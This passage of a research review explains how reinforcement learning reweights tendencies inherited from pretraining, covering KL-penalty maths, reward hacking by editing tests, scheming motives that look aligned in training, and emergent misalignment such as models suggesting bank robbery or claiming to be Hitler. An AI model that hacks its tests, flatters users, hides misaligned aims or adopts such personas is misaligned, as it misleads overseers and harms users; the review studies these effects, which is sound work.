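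Halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share of attempts that edit the tests from about one in fifty to nearly all. The change is abrupt because the penalty for editing the tests every time falls from above the reward to below it. A model that always edited them would have a KL divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8, so the penalty would be 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.69 at $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty equals the reward at a $\beta$ of about 0.072.

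Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the prior, making a behavior rarer gives less protection than one might expect. A one-in-a-trillion behavior is a million times rarer than the one in the table, but it reaches 50% at a $\beta$ of 0.036, about half the $\beta$ for that behavior. For a prior of exactly zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalty prevents the trained model from giving the response any probability, and that as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, probability concentrates on the best-rewarded response that the starting model allows.

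In logarithmic form, the formula also separates what is inherited from what reward adds. A tendency's log-odds after training equal its log-odds before training plus its reward advantage divided by $\beta$. For test-editing at $\beta = 0.05$, that is $-13.8 + 20 = 6.2$. The first number comes from the prior and the second from the reward, so neither "inherited" nor "created" describes the outcome well.

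When two tendencies earn the same reward, training multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The coding model made 30 honest repairs and 2 test edits in 100 attempts and failed the other 68 times. At $\beta = 0.1$, the failures almost disappear, leaving about 94% honest repairs and 6% test edits. The reversal imagined earlier, to 5 honest repairs and 90 test edits, can't happen at this optimum if both kinds of success earn the same reward. Something else would have to favor editing, such as other training problems that the model can pass only by editing the tests.

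Actual training may not reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is weak, a network will tend to collapse onto a few correct outputs, because always producing one correct answer is much easier to learn than matching the optimum's spread over many. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that the optimum is itself often concentrated when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. The ratios are fixed, so if the prior strongly favored one kind of correct answer, the optimum will too.

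A rare behavior also has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. If a model edits tests in one in a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 attempts would include no test edit.

### Training without the penalty

Geodesic, a research group that studies how the pre-RL checkpoint shapes later training, published a small mathematical model in 2026 of what happens without a penalty. The simulated policy chooses among three actions. Each action $i$ has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

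$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Training changes the scores in whichever direction raises the average reward, $\bar R = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Raising one score makes that action more likely at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and makes each other action $j$ less likely at a rate of $p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i)r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

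The update to each score is therefore the action's probability times its advantage over the average. The probability is a factor because the model can learn from an action only as often as it tries it.

It also gives common actions a head start that grows. If two actions earn the same reward, their advantages are always equal, but the likelier one gets the larger update. That makes it likelier still, and so on. Geodesic describes this as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Suppose actions A and B both earn 1 and a third action, failing, earns 0. If A starts at 20% and B at 10%, solving the equations gives:

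| A | B | Failing | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 3 to 1 |
| 80% | 13% | 7% | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 11 to 1 |

Early in training, B becomes more common because it is much better than failing. It then declines relative to A, even though both receive the same reward. At the penalized optimum, the ratio between them would have stayed at 2 to 1.

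*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves two results for any number of actions under this kind of training, provided the rewards are not all equal. The probability of every action that earns less than the maximum reward eventually falls toward zero. Among the actions that earn the maximum, the ratio of a more likely action's probability to a less likely one's always increases.

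Their proof of the second result uses the quantity $v_i = e^{-\theta_i}$, which gets smaller as an action becomes more likely. The values for two equally rewarded actions fall at the same speed, so the difference between them stays constant. In the example, if A and B start with values of 5 and 10, A is twice as likely as B. When the values have fallen to 1 and 6, the difference is still 5, but A is six times as likely as B.

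This growing lead depends on how the algorithm takes its steps. Barzdukas and colleagues show that a different method, natural gradient ascent, gives the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how a strategy spreads through a population:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

Under this equation, the probabilities of equally rewarded actions keep their original ratio. The equation's solution after training for time $t$ is $p_i(t) \propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$, which is the penalized optimum with $1/\beta$ replaced by $t$. In this idealized setting, training longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

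The calculations so far assume that training uses the exact average over all possible attempts. Geodesic also simulated training on small samples. In one simulation, two equally rewarded actions started out equally likely. Different runs ended up with quite different mixtures of the two, depending on which action the policy happened to try more often at the start. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the variation. If language models behave like this, two runs from the same checkpoint with the same reward could produce different tendencies by chance.

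### When hacking pays better

Equal rewards are a special case, since a hack that always works usually earns more than faithful work that sometimes fails. In Geodesic's second case, the model can solve 80% of tasks faithfully, so faithful work earns an average reward of 0.8, while hacking earns 1.0. The policy learns to hack if the two start out equally likely, but it learns faithful work first if hacking starts out rare enough.

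Suppose the model starts out working faithfully 9% of the time, hacking 1% and failing 90%. The average reward is 0.082. The update to the score for faithful work is $0.09 \times 0.718$, or about 0.065, and the update for hacking is $0.01 \times 0.918$, or about 0.009. The score for faithful work rises about seven times as fast despite the lower reward, because the model works faithfully nine times as often as it hacks.

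But as the failures disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8 and faithful work is no longer better than average, while hacking still has an advantage of almost 0.2. From then on, training can only raise the reward by increasing hacking, and given enough steps it does. Geodesic's simulations show paths that first head toward faithful work and then turn sharply toward hacking, so a good starting point delays hacking in this model but doesn't prevent it.

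The length of the delay matters a great deal in practice, because no developer trains forever. Once only faithful work and hacking remain, the log-odds of hacking, $L$, grow according to

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2 \times 0.2 \times p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of hacking. Starting from 1%, hacking needs about 270 units of training time to reach 50%. Starting from one in a million, it needs about 2.5 million units, more than 9,000 times as long. Under the replicator equation, the corresponding times are about 23 and 69, so the much rarer behavior takes only three times as long. A low prior can therefore be a strong safeguard or a weak one, depending on the update rule, which makes the dramatic result at $\beta = 0.05$ a poor guide to what a training run of ordinary length will do.

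Sampling makes the safeguard less dependable. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points led to faithful work when training used exact averages, but led to hacking in a fraction of the runs that used samples. In those runs, the policy happened to try hacking early, and training reinforced it.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Geodesic's third case is the most relevant to goals. The model chooses among three "cognitive patterns" (competing desires, drives or motivations), each of which produces an action. The ineffective pattern usually fails the task. The aligned pattern completes it both in training and elsewhere. The misaligned pattern completes it just as well in training but leads to different behavior when conditions change.

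Reward depends only on the action, so each pattern's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to. The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same effective reward, so the calculation is the same as for the two equally rewarded actions above. If the aligned pattern starts at 20% and the misaligned one at 10%, training takes them to 90% and 8%. If we swap the starting shares, the misaligned pattern ends at 90% instead. The reward curves are identical in both cases, so a developer watching them would learn which model they had only when it encountered a situation unlike training.

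Here the prior almost entirely determines the motive, even though training has transformed the behavior. This is the clearest case in which a language model could inherit a goal from pretraining while reward explains why the model acts on it so often. We can't use this calculation to find the starting shares in a real checkpoint, or to determine whether a language model has separate motives of this kind at all.

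A small difference in reward would change the result. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive, one that behaves well in training to serve a hidden aim, might sometimes defect during training and lose reward. Suppose it defected in 5% of attempts and earned an average reward of 0.95, while a sincere motive earned 1. The sincere motive would then win in the long run, even from a much smaller starting share. The prior determines which motive wins only to the extent that the motives behave alike throughout training.

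Geodesic presents all this as a source of intuitions and says that toy models don't prove large language models will show the same effects.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea in language models by building the mixture of patterns themselves. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small model, Gemma 3 1B, two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the name of the active character. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

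Next they applied reinforcement learning using only questions labeled A, rewarding the correct answer but not the name. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although these were the same questions with a different label. Training on B questions instead selected Bob and reversed the results, so the model had not lost the ability to answer questions labeled B.

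The pattern also appeared in other models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, where accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on one label and fell to zero on the other. It appeared again in a different format, where nothing named the active character but one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training only on B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, though the reward did not take language into account.

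Another version labeled questions with years. The starting mixture contained three characters that answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Training on questions labeled 2025 rewards the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, since both answer them. The 2025 character, which started with three times the share of the 2026 character, ended up with 81% of responses, so the 2026 character had at most 19%. We would expect this if the prior determines which of two equally rewarded patterns prevails, though the figures are too close to the original 3-to-1 ratio to show whether the lead grew. After a second round of training, on questions labeled 2026, the 2026 character produced 96% of responses. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout because no character in the mixture answered them.

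These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a whole pattern of behavior, including parts that were never rewarded. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens naturally, because Barzdukas and colleagues gave their models sharply separate characters with fixed rules. An ordinary checkpoint may have many overlapping tendencies that training can alter one at a time. The researchers acknowledge that their examples are artificial, and they found it difficult to combine the more realistic variations in a single experiment.

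### Where the prior comes from

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris had made the general argument without equations in 2025, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a "cognitive pattern" as any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, from a narrow habit to a long-term aim. The more a pattern causes behavior that training selects, the more influence it gains. Predicting which patterns a model will end up with also requires accounting for "implicit priors", their term for everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely.

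The essay compares the procedure to Bayesian inference, which combines a prior belief with new evidence, and the penalized optimum has exactly this form. The motive with the largest update therefore doesn't always become the most common. For example, a motive that starts out a thousand times rarer than another will still be rarer after training if reward multiplies its odds by a factor 55 times larger. This is the essay's reason for not expecting trained models to have the motives that would earn the most reward.

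In the essay, implicit priors come from more than the training text. A simplicity prior favors general motives, such as wanting reward, because a single motive can produce good behavior in every task. A speed prior favors narrow habits, since a model with a habit of passing tests can skip the reasoning about why passing them is useful. There is also a counting argument for long-term aims. Many different ones would lead a model to seek high scores for now, so together they might be likely even if each one is not. If training favors a motive because it is simple, the motive wasn't inherited from pretraining in the sense the reweighting argument needs, and could instead reflect how networks learn.

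Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation of the training text to matter less as developers optimize behavior harder. The arithmetic supports this for tendencies that earn different amounts of reward, because the reward term keeps growing while the prior term stays fixed. But when two motives earn the same reward, longer training doesn't reduce the prior's influence, because the ratio between them either stays at its original value or moves further toward the motive the prior favored.

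Developers also select among tendencies, in addition to reward, when they test models before release and change the training because they dislike the results. A model that wants reward might fail a test that offers a high score for doing something harmful, whereas one that wants to be released would have reason to pass. The essay also concedes that its approach will be of little use if the outcome depends strongly on the path training takes. For example, a model caught early using a crude hack might stop trying anything similar, and so never discover a subtle version that would have gone unpunished.

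### Forecasting a large training run

Toy models and planted characters leave open whether such calculations work on a model that a company trains for use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to find out. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model with open weights, and its main reinforcement learning campaign generated more than 100 million attempts. At that scale, a behavior that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about a hundred times even if training didn't encourage it.

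Reflection used the same rule as Geodesic, in which a behavior's score changes by its probability times its advantage. Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, and its rewards are higher than those of the alternatives by $g$ standard deviations, measured among attempts at the same task. Its average advantage is then $g(1-\pi)$, and that of the alternatives is $-g\pi$. Multiplying each by its probability and taking the difference gives the change in the behavior's log-odds:

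$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ sets how fast the training recipe learns. Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, though it has the extra factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which made rare hacking spread so slowly in the calculation above. A behavior at 1% gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one at 50% with the same value of $g$. A behavior grows when $g$ is positive, shrinks when $g$ is negative, and stays at about its original level when $g$ is close to zero.

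To make a forecast, Reflection used a few dozen groups of scored attempts to measure $\pi$ and $g$ before reinforcement learning began. It estimated $\kappa\eta$ from one completed run and reused that value for the others. A related equation uses the spread of scores among attempts at the same task to predict how much the reward will rise.

Across 318 training runs, the equation's predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the starting model's pass@k ceiling. Squaring these correlations shows that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling alone for about 21%. This fits the earlier finding that two checkpoints with nearly identical pass@k can respond very differently to the same training.

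Those correlations are for gains in reward, so they don't show how well a behavior's starting prevalence alone would predict its final prevalence, or how much its selective advantage adds to the prediction. For behaviors, Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether various kinds of misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced the unwanted behaviors. The examples it names are rigid response templates and unnecessary formatting, which are tendencies but hardly goals.

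Reflection also wanted its model to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, but the starting model did this too rarely for the behavior to be reinforced. Reflection therefore first added examples to supervised fine-tuning, two-thirds of them abstentions, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, of the test questions on which the model abstained when reasoning briefly, it answered 41% wrongly when reasoning at length. Afterward, it answered 12% wrongly. Reflection says the training taught the model no new facts, so the model's tendency to abstain changed a good deal while its knowledge stayed the same.

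### Two reports that seem to disagree

Reflection developed its method partly in response to reports that most safety-related behavior is already in place before reinforcement learning. One of these reports came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in June 2026. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them the usual supervised fine-tuning but none of the later stages, and compared them with the released models. Results were very similar on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, awareness of being tested and reward hacking, which the team measured by how often a model cheated when asked to make an algorithm run faster. The team warned against assuming that other model families would behave the same way. Reflection also cites a report of a similar result for Olmo 3, an open model.

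Other experiments show large changes during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* presents two environments that induce reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. In the other, the model earns part of its reward in a medical conversation by flattering the user. Reflection falls in between. The checkpoint before reinforcement learning predicts which behaviors a model will have, but how common they are can change greatly.

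The equation suggests how all of these results could be right. A behavior should stay near its original level if it earns about as much reward as its alternatives or hardly ever occurs, and this may be the situation for most of what Google DeepMind measured. A training environment with a loophole, by contrast, gives one misbehavior a large advantage and many chances to occur. Checking this explanation would require knowing the rewards in Gemini's training. Even if it is right, the Gemini comparison shows only that the behavior was in place after supervised fine-tuning, which may have added the behavior itself, so the comparison can't trace it to pretraining.

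### Fixed categories, one task and nothing new

All of these calculations assume that each category of behavior has a fixed reward, but a model also gets better at tasks during training. If faithful work improves from a success rate of 80% to 95%, the reward advantage of hacking falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the first gap multiplies the odds of hacking by about 55 and the second by only 2.7. Harder tasks would widen the gap again, so the pressure toward hacking will tend to rise and fall during a run.

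Training can also change the mix of behaviors within a category. Suppose a tendency earns a reward of 1 in half of its attempts and 0 in the other half. If we treated it as a single behavior with a reward of 0.5, the penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its prior by 148. But training rewards only the successful half, so the correct factor for the whole category is about 11,000, nearly all of it from that half. The tendency that grows may therefore be considerably narrower than the one we measured.

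Geodesic's model also has only one task, while a real model trains on thousands, and what it learns on one carries over to others. For example, Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which users left out information and the model had to ask for it. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, which a calculation based on those conversations alone would have missed. Reflection had to add a penalty for these questions and another for withholding content. *Physics of RL* (2026) extends the arithmetic to many environments, where more varied training can make up for a lower prior.

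Finally, the calculations start from a list of behaviors and cannot add to it. Whether this matters depends on how much behavior each item on the list covers. In the 50-step task described earlier, a list of individual steps would have been complete from the start, but a list of the full solutions seen before training would have missed the one that worked.

Rare behaviors are also harder to predict with a forecast like Reflection's, because they must appear in the attempts sampled before training starts. If a developer scores fifty groups of eight attempts, a behavior that occurs once in a thousand attempts has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in any of the 400.

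## Narrow training that changes broad character

In the Alice and Bob experiments, researchers planted the characters and reinforcement learning then selected one. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it misbehave broadly, looks like a similar process with characters that nobody planted. It is probably the best evidence that a trained model's character comes from its pretraining text, although most of it comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

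### From insecure code to bank robbery

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. Afterward, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans.

Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open-ended questions and having another model grade the answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions from Betley and colleagues, and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below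 30 out of 100 for alignment. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. When they fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, the share never rose above 0.5%, so the subject matter alone wasn't responsible. The exact rates depend on a short list of questions and fixed cutoffs, which critics have called unrealistic.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the insecure-code result and extended it to eight kinds of wrong advice, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on each kind made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training,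 so it doesn't depend on undoing that training.

### A feature for morally questionable characters

To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Du and colleagues used to find formatting features. They fitted it to GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then compared the activity of its 2.1 million features on the test questions before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model would misbehave.

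Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions by having it play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

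Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though behavioral tests still detected nothing wrong at that level.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four models they studied. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature connected with "evil" jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect. Strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant had the opposite effect, cutting one model's misalignment from 23% to under 2%. Because this method compares activity on a fixed list of features, it can show that old features became stronger but would miss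 any new ones that fine-tuning had built.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when such representations form, using published checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The researchers had checkpoints continue stories about a character who wants to cause harm and about a harmless one, and took the difference between the average activations as a direction for "evil". A direction extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still made the finished assistant's answers more evil when added to its activations. Its similarity to the final direction was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical, so pretraining went on refining it for a long time.

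Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the effect of adding this direction more than any other later training stage. The RLVR stage changed it little. This may reflect the rewards more than reinforcement learning in general, since a program that checks answers is unlikely to score a cruel character above or below a kind one.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the text their features came from. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents included fan-site pages about villains, accounts of coercive control and descriptions of how to get around restrictions. But fine-tuning on these documents didn't reproduce the effect. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time.

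Training on short requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misalignment, with far less incoherence. Training the same model on requests and answers based on random documents produced 4.0%. So the villainous content mattered, and so did either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, text about villains gives a model the concept of a villain without making its assistant one. The researchers couldn't test whether removing the documents from pretraining would weaken the features.

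### Why the change doesn't stay narrow

A model could have learned to write bad code and otherwise behaved as before. One way to see why it might not is to treat each training example as evidence about who is writing. Suppose that at the start the writer is a careful assistant with probability 99.9% and a malicious one with probability 0.1%. The careful assistant slips an unannounced security hole into 1% of programs, and the malicious one into 50%. Each bad program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

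$$\frac{1}{999} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{50}{999} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{2500}{999} \approx 2.5$$

After two examples, the malicious writer is already the better guess, and the dataset contains 6,000.

A third character, one who is malicious only when writing Python, would also explain the data. If this character writes security holes half the time, as the generally malicious one does, the examples fit both equally well, and the choice between them depends on the prior. The same is true of two motives that earn equal reward. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, argued that such a narrow personality would be very strange and wouldn't appear in the pretraining data.

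Rarity alone doesn't fully explain the preference for a general villain. If the narrow character wrote security holes 60% of the time, each example would favor it over the general one by a factor of 1.2, which compounds to about 80 million after 100 examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn a narrow solution if training includes an added KL penalty. But the general solution fitted the training examples better, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on how the model handled pretraining text. The preference therefore seems to come partly from how networks learn and partly from their pretraining text.

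Evans's team also changed a model's character without training it on any bad behavior. They fine-tuned it on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favorite composer, that together fit Adolf Hitler but never named him. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views. Only knowledge of Hitler seems to connect a taste for Wagner with plans to expand Germany's territory, and the model got that knowledge from pretraining.

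A changed character may appear only in some contexts. When the team trained a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poison, the model gave ordinary advice about making money, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Wang and colleagues also found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated the misbehavior, but Evans's team found that such corrections often leave misalignment that reappears when a question resembles the original training examples.

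### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues combined these ideas in February 2026 as the persona selection model. According to this account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. People who use a chatbot mostly interact with that character, so its traits are the best guide to what the chatbot will do. The theory predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Training on insecure code should therefore damage the Assistant's character less when the user has asked for insecure code, and experiments on inoculation prompting support this.

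In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models. They had each model play up to 275 roles and calculated the main ways its activations differed from role to role. In every model, the largest difference ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other. Each model's default behavior lay very close to the consultants' end.

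They then took the direction from finished models and added it to the activations of two base models. This made the base models more likely to describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, when completing "My job is to", and less likely to describe a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues concluded that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining and later picks up other associations, such as being an AI.

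The models drifted away from this end of the axis in conversations with emotionally distressed users and in philosophical discussions about AI. They gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of a set of dangerous questions, but to 65–89% when a jailbreak told them to play a character likely to comply. If the Assistant has goals, a change of topic or a paragraph of instructions can evidently replace them with another character's.

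Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect later training to reuse characters. One is the reweighting view, which they consider poorly understood. Models' difficulty learning the ciphers supports this view, but small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, which is evidence against it.

The other reason would apply even if training could build something new. A network that can simulate thousands of people pursuing their goals already has a general mechanism for pursuing goals, so training only has to set which goals it pursues. Assistant training also consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a human-like character could plausibly take part. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes instead of growing a second set. The analogy is a reasonable argument that reuse is the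 easiest route for training, but it doesn't establish how strongly training favors it.

They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the theory covers, and describe a range of views:

- On the operating system view, the network runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. Any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the router view, training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters, and the choice can serve an aim that no character has.
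- On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has alien aims and plays the Assistant as a mask that it could take off.

Suppose developers train a model that knows about the 2024 Olympics to deny knowing anything about them. The model might learn to play a liar. On the router view, it might instead switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. The user would be misled even though that character honestly doesn't know the answer.

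The hidden influence could also be human-like. Another character might be playing the Assistant, or the network might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt.

If the operating system view is right, a model's goals are traits of a character it learned from text, even if training altered them. If the model is instead a shoggoth, its goals could come from reward, as a chess network's must.

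Marks and colleagues have some evidence against a strong shoggoth view, in which an underlying agent only uses the Assistant as a mask. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model would. An underlying agent might have shown some consistent purpose here.

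### When the training signal is a reward

A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about malice than an answer written by a model pretending to be malicious. Wang and colleagues therefore trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before answering, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or car repair. Misalignment again spread to other subjects, and the model's reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona". The researchers argue that if so little information can produce general misalignment, training may draw on an existing representation.

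In these experiments, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. Supervised fine-tuning had not produced this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when a model learns from its own attempts, and the calculations of selective advantage imply the same.

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model on repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff. The reward was the model's own payoff and didn't depend on any judgment of right or wrong. Because the opponent was cooperative, the model learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly than the starting model on other tests, including a game about dividing money with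 someone who has no say and a questionnaire about narcissism.

A narrow rule such as "take the option that pays most" could explain how the model divided the money. It explains the questionnaire answers less well, because agreeing with narcissistic statements earns nothing. A selfish character would explain both, but Jiao and colleagues measured only behavior, so we don't know whether training strengthened an existing representation of selfishness.

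Selfishness has an obvious connection to the payoffs, but *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes an attempt to remove every such connection. The researchers trained language models to move through mazes whose tiles showed emoji with no emotional associations, such as a ruler or a card index. One emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. The researchers then compared the models' activations on moves toward each of these two emoji and extracted one direction for reward and another for punishment.

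The two directions were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment direction during unrelated tasks made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more often, express more doubt and keep retracing their reasoning. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave similar results, so the effects didn't come from the emoji themselves.

The directions also had these effects on copies of the models that had never seen a maze, but in those copies the axis didn't distinguish good moves in the maze from bad ones. The researchers interpret the axis as an existing estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. On this interpretation, pretraining supplied a general sense of success and failure, and reward gave the model a new goal by teaching it that reaching a ruler counts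 as success.

An informal replication, *functional wellbeing*, suggests that the link forms as a model learns the task. In the larger of two Qwen models, the reward and punishment directions were at most slightly aligned early in training (similarity 0.15) and strongly opposed once the model had mastered the maze (−0.86). In a Llama model that never mastered it, the similarity stayed near zero.

The main effects also largely persisted when the original researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Language model training in general therefore probably draws on existing representations, and these results are not evidence that reward affects a model's goals in a way that other training methods don't.

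### Behavior that is hard to assign to a character

In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored its preferred task while completing a user's message, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the persona account. Claude was writing as the user, who had no reason to get the result that Claude prefers. The bias was systematic across 50 combinations of five preferred tasks, five dispreferred tasks and the two sides of the coin, and the base model did not show it. Marks and colleagues found something similar when they gave Claude the start of a set of instructions for producing anthrax, again outside any conversation, and it always changed the subject.

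Several of the views Marks and colleagues describe can explain these results. The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, in which case the operating system view could still be correct.

The leakage explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any result in which the text matches the Assistant's preferences. A more informative experiment would be to look for text that consistently favors something the Assistant doesn't want.

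Some representations in finished models are also new. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features with no counterpart in the base model, many related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, the new features made up less than 1% of the total. Nobody yet knows whether these features extend the Assistant character or belong to something else.

A broader objection is that strong reinforcement learning can make the reasoning that models write before they answer hard for people to follow and a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. If reinforcement learning only chose among characters, this reasoning should continue to read like a person's thoughts. Critics conclude that weak reinforcement learning may resemble choosing a character, but strong reinforcement learning produces whatever strategy earns reward, whether or not any human-like character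 would use it.

Marks and colleagues reply to part of this, saying it's unclear whether their theory predicts readable reasoning. The reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but the network might instead treat it as scratch work for figuring out what the Assistant would say.

They also argue that strange behavior can result from a network failing to portray the Assistant as intended. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong, and a network that can't count letters will produce an Assistant that can't either. This explains odd mistakes well, but it explains odd reasoning that raises the score less well, because training would reinforce that reasoning for its success.

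Marks and colleagues concede that their theory may describe future models less well. They write that much larger amounts of post-training would give a model more opportunities to develop goals outside any character, and would generally make it less like its base model. Training for work unlike anything humans do, such as running hundreds of factories directly, might also make existing characters less useful. But each new model's pretraining data includes text about earlier chatbots, which gives the model a more detailed AI character to draw on. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though this was an informal impression.

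Evans takes a similar position in Qureshi's interview. He guesses that most of the sophisticated goal-directed behavior in current models comes from the characters they play, but he thinks reward hacking may point to a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant.

### What pretraining supplied and what training decided

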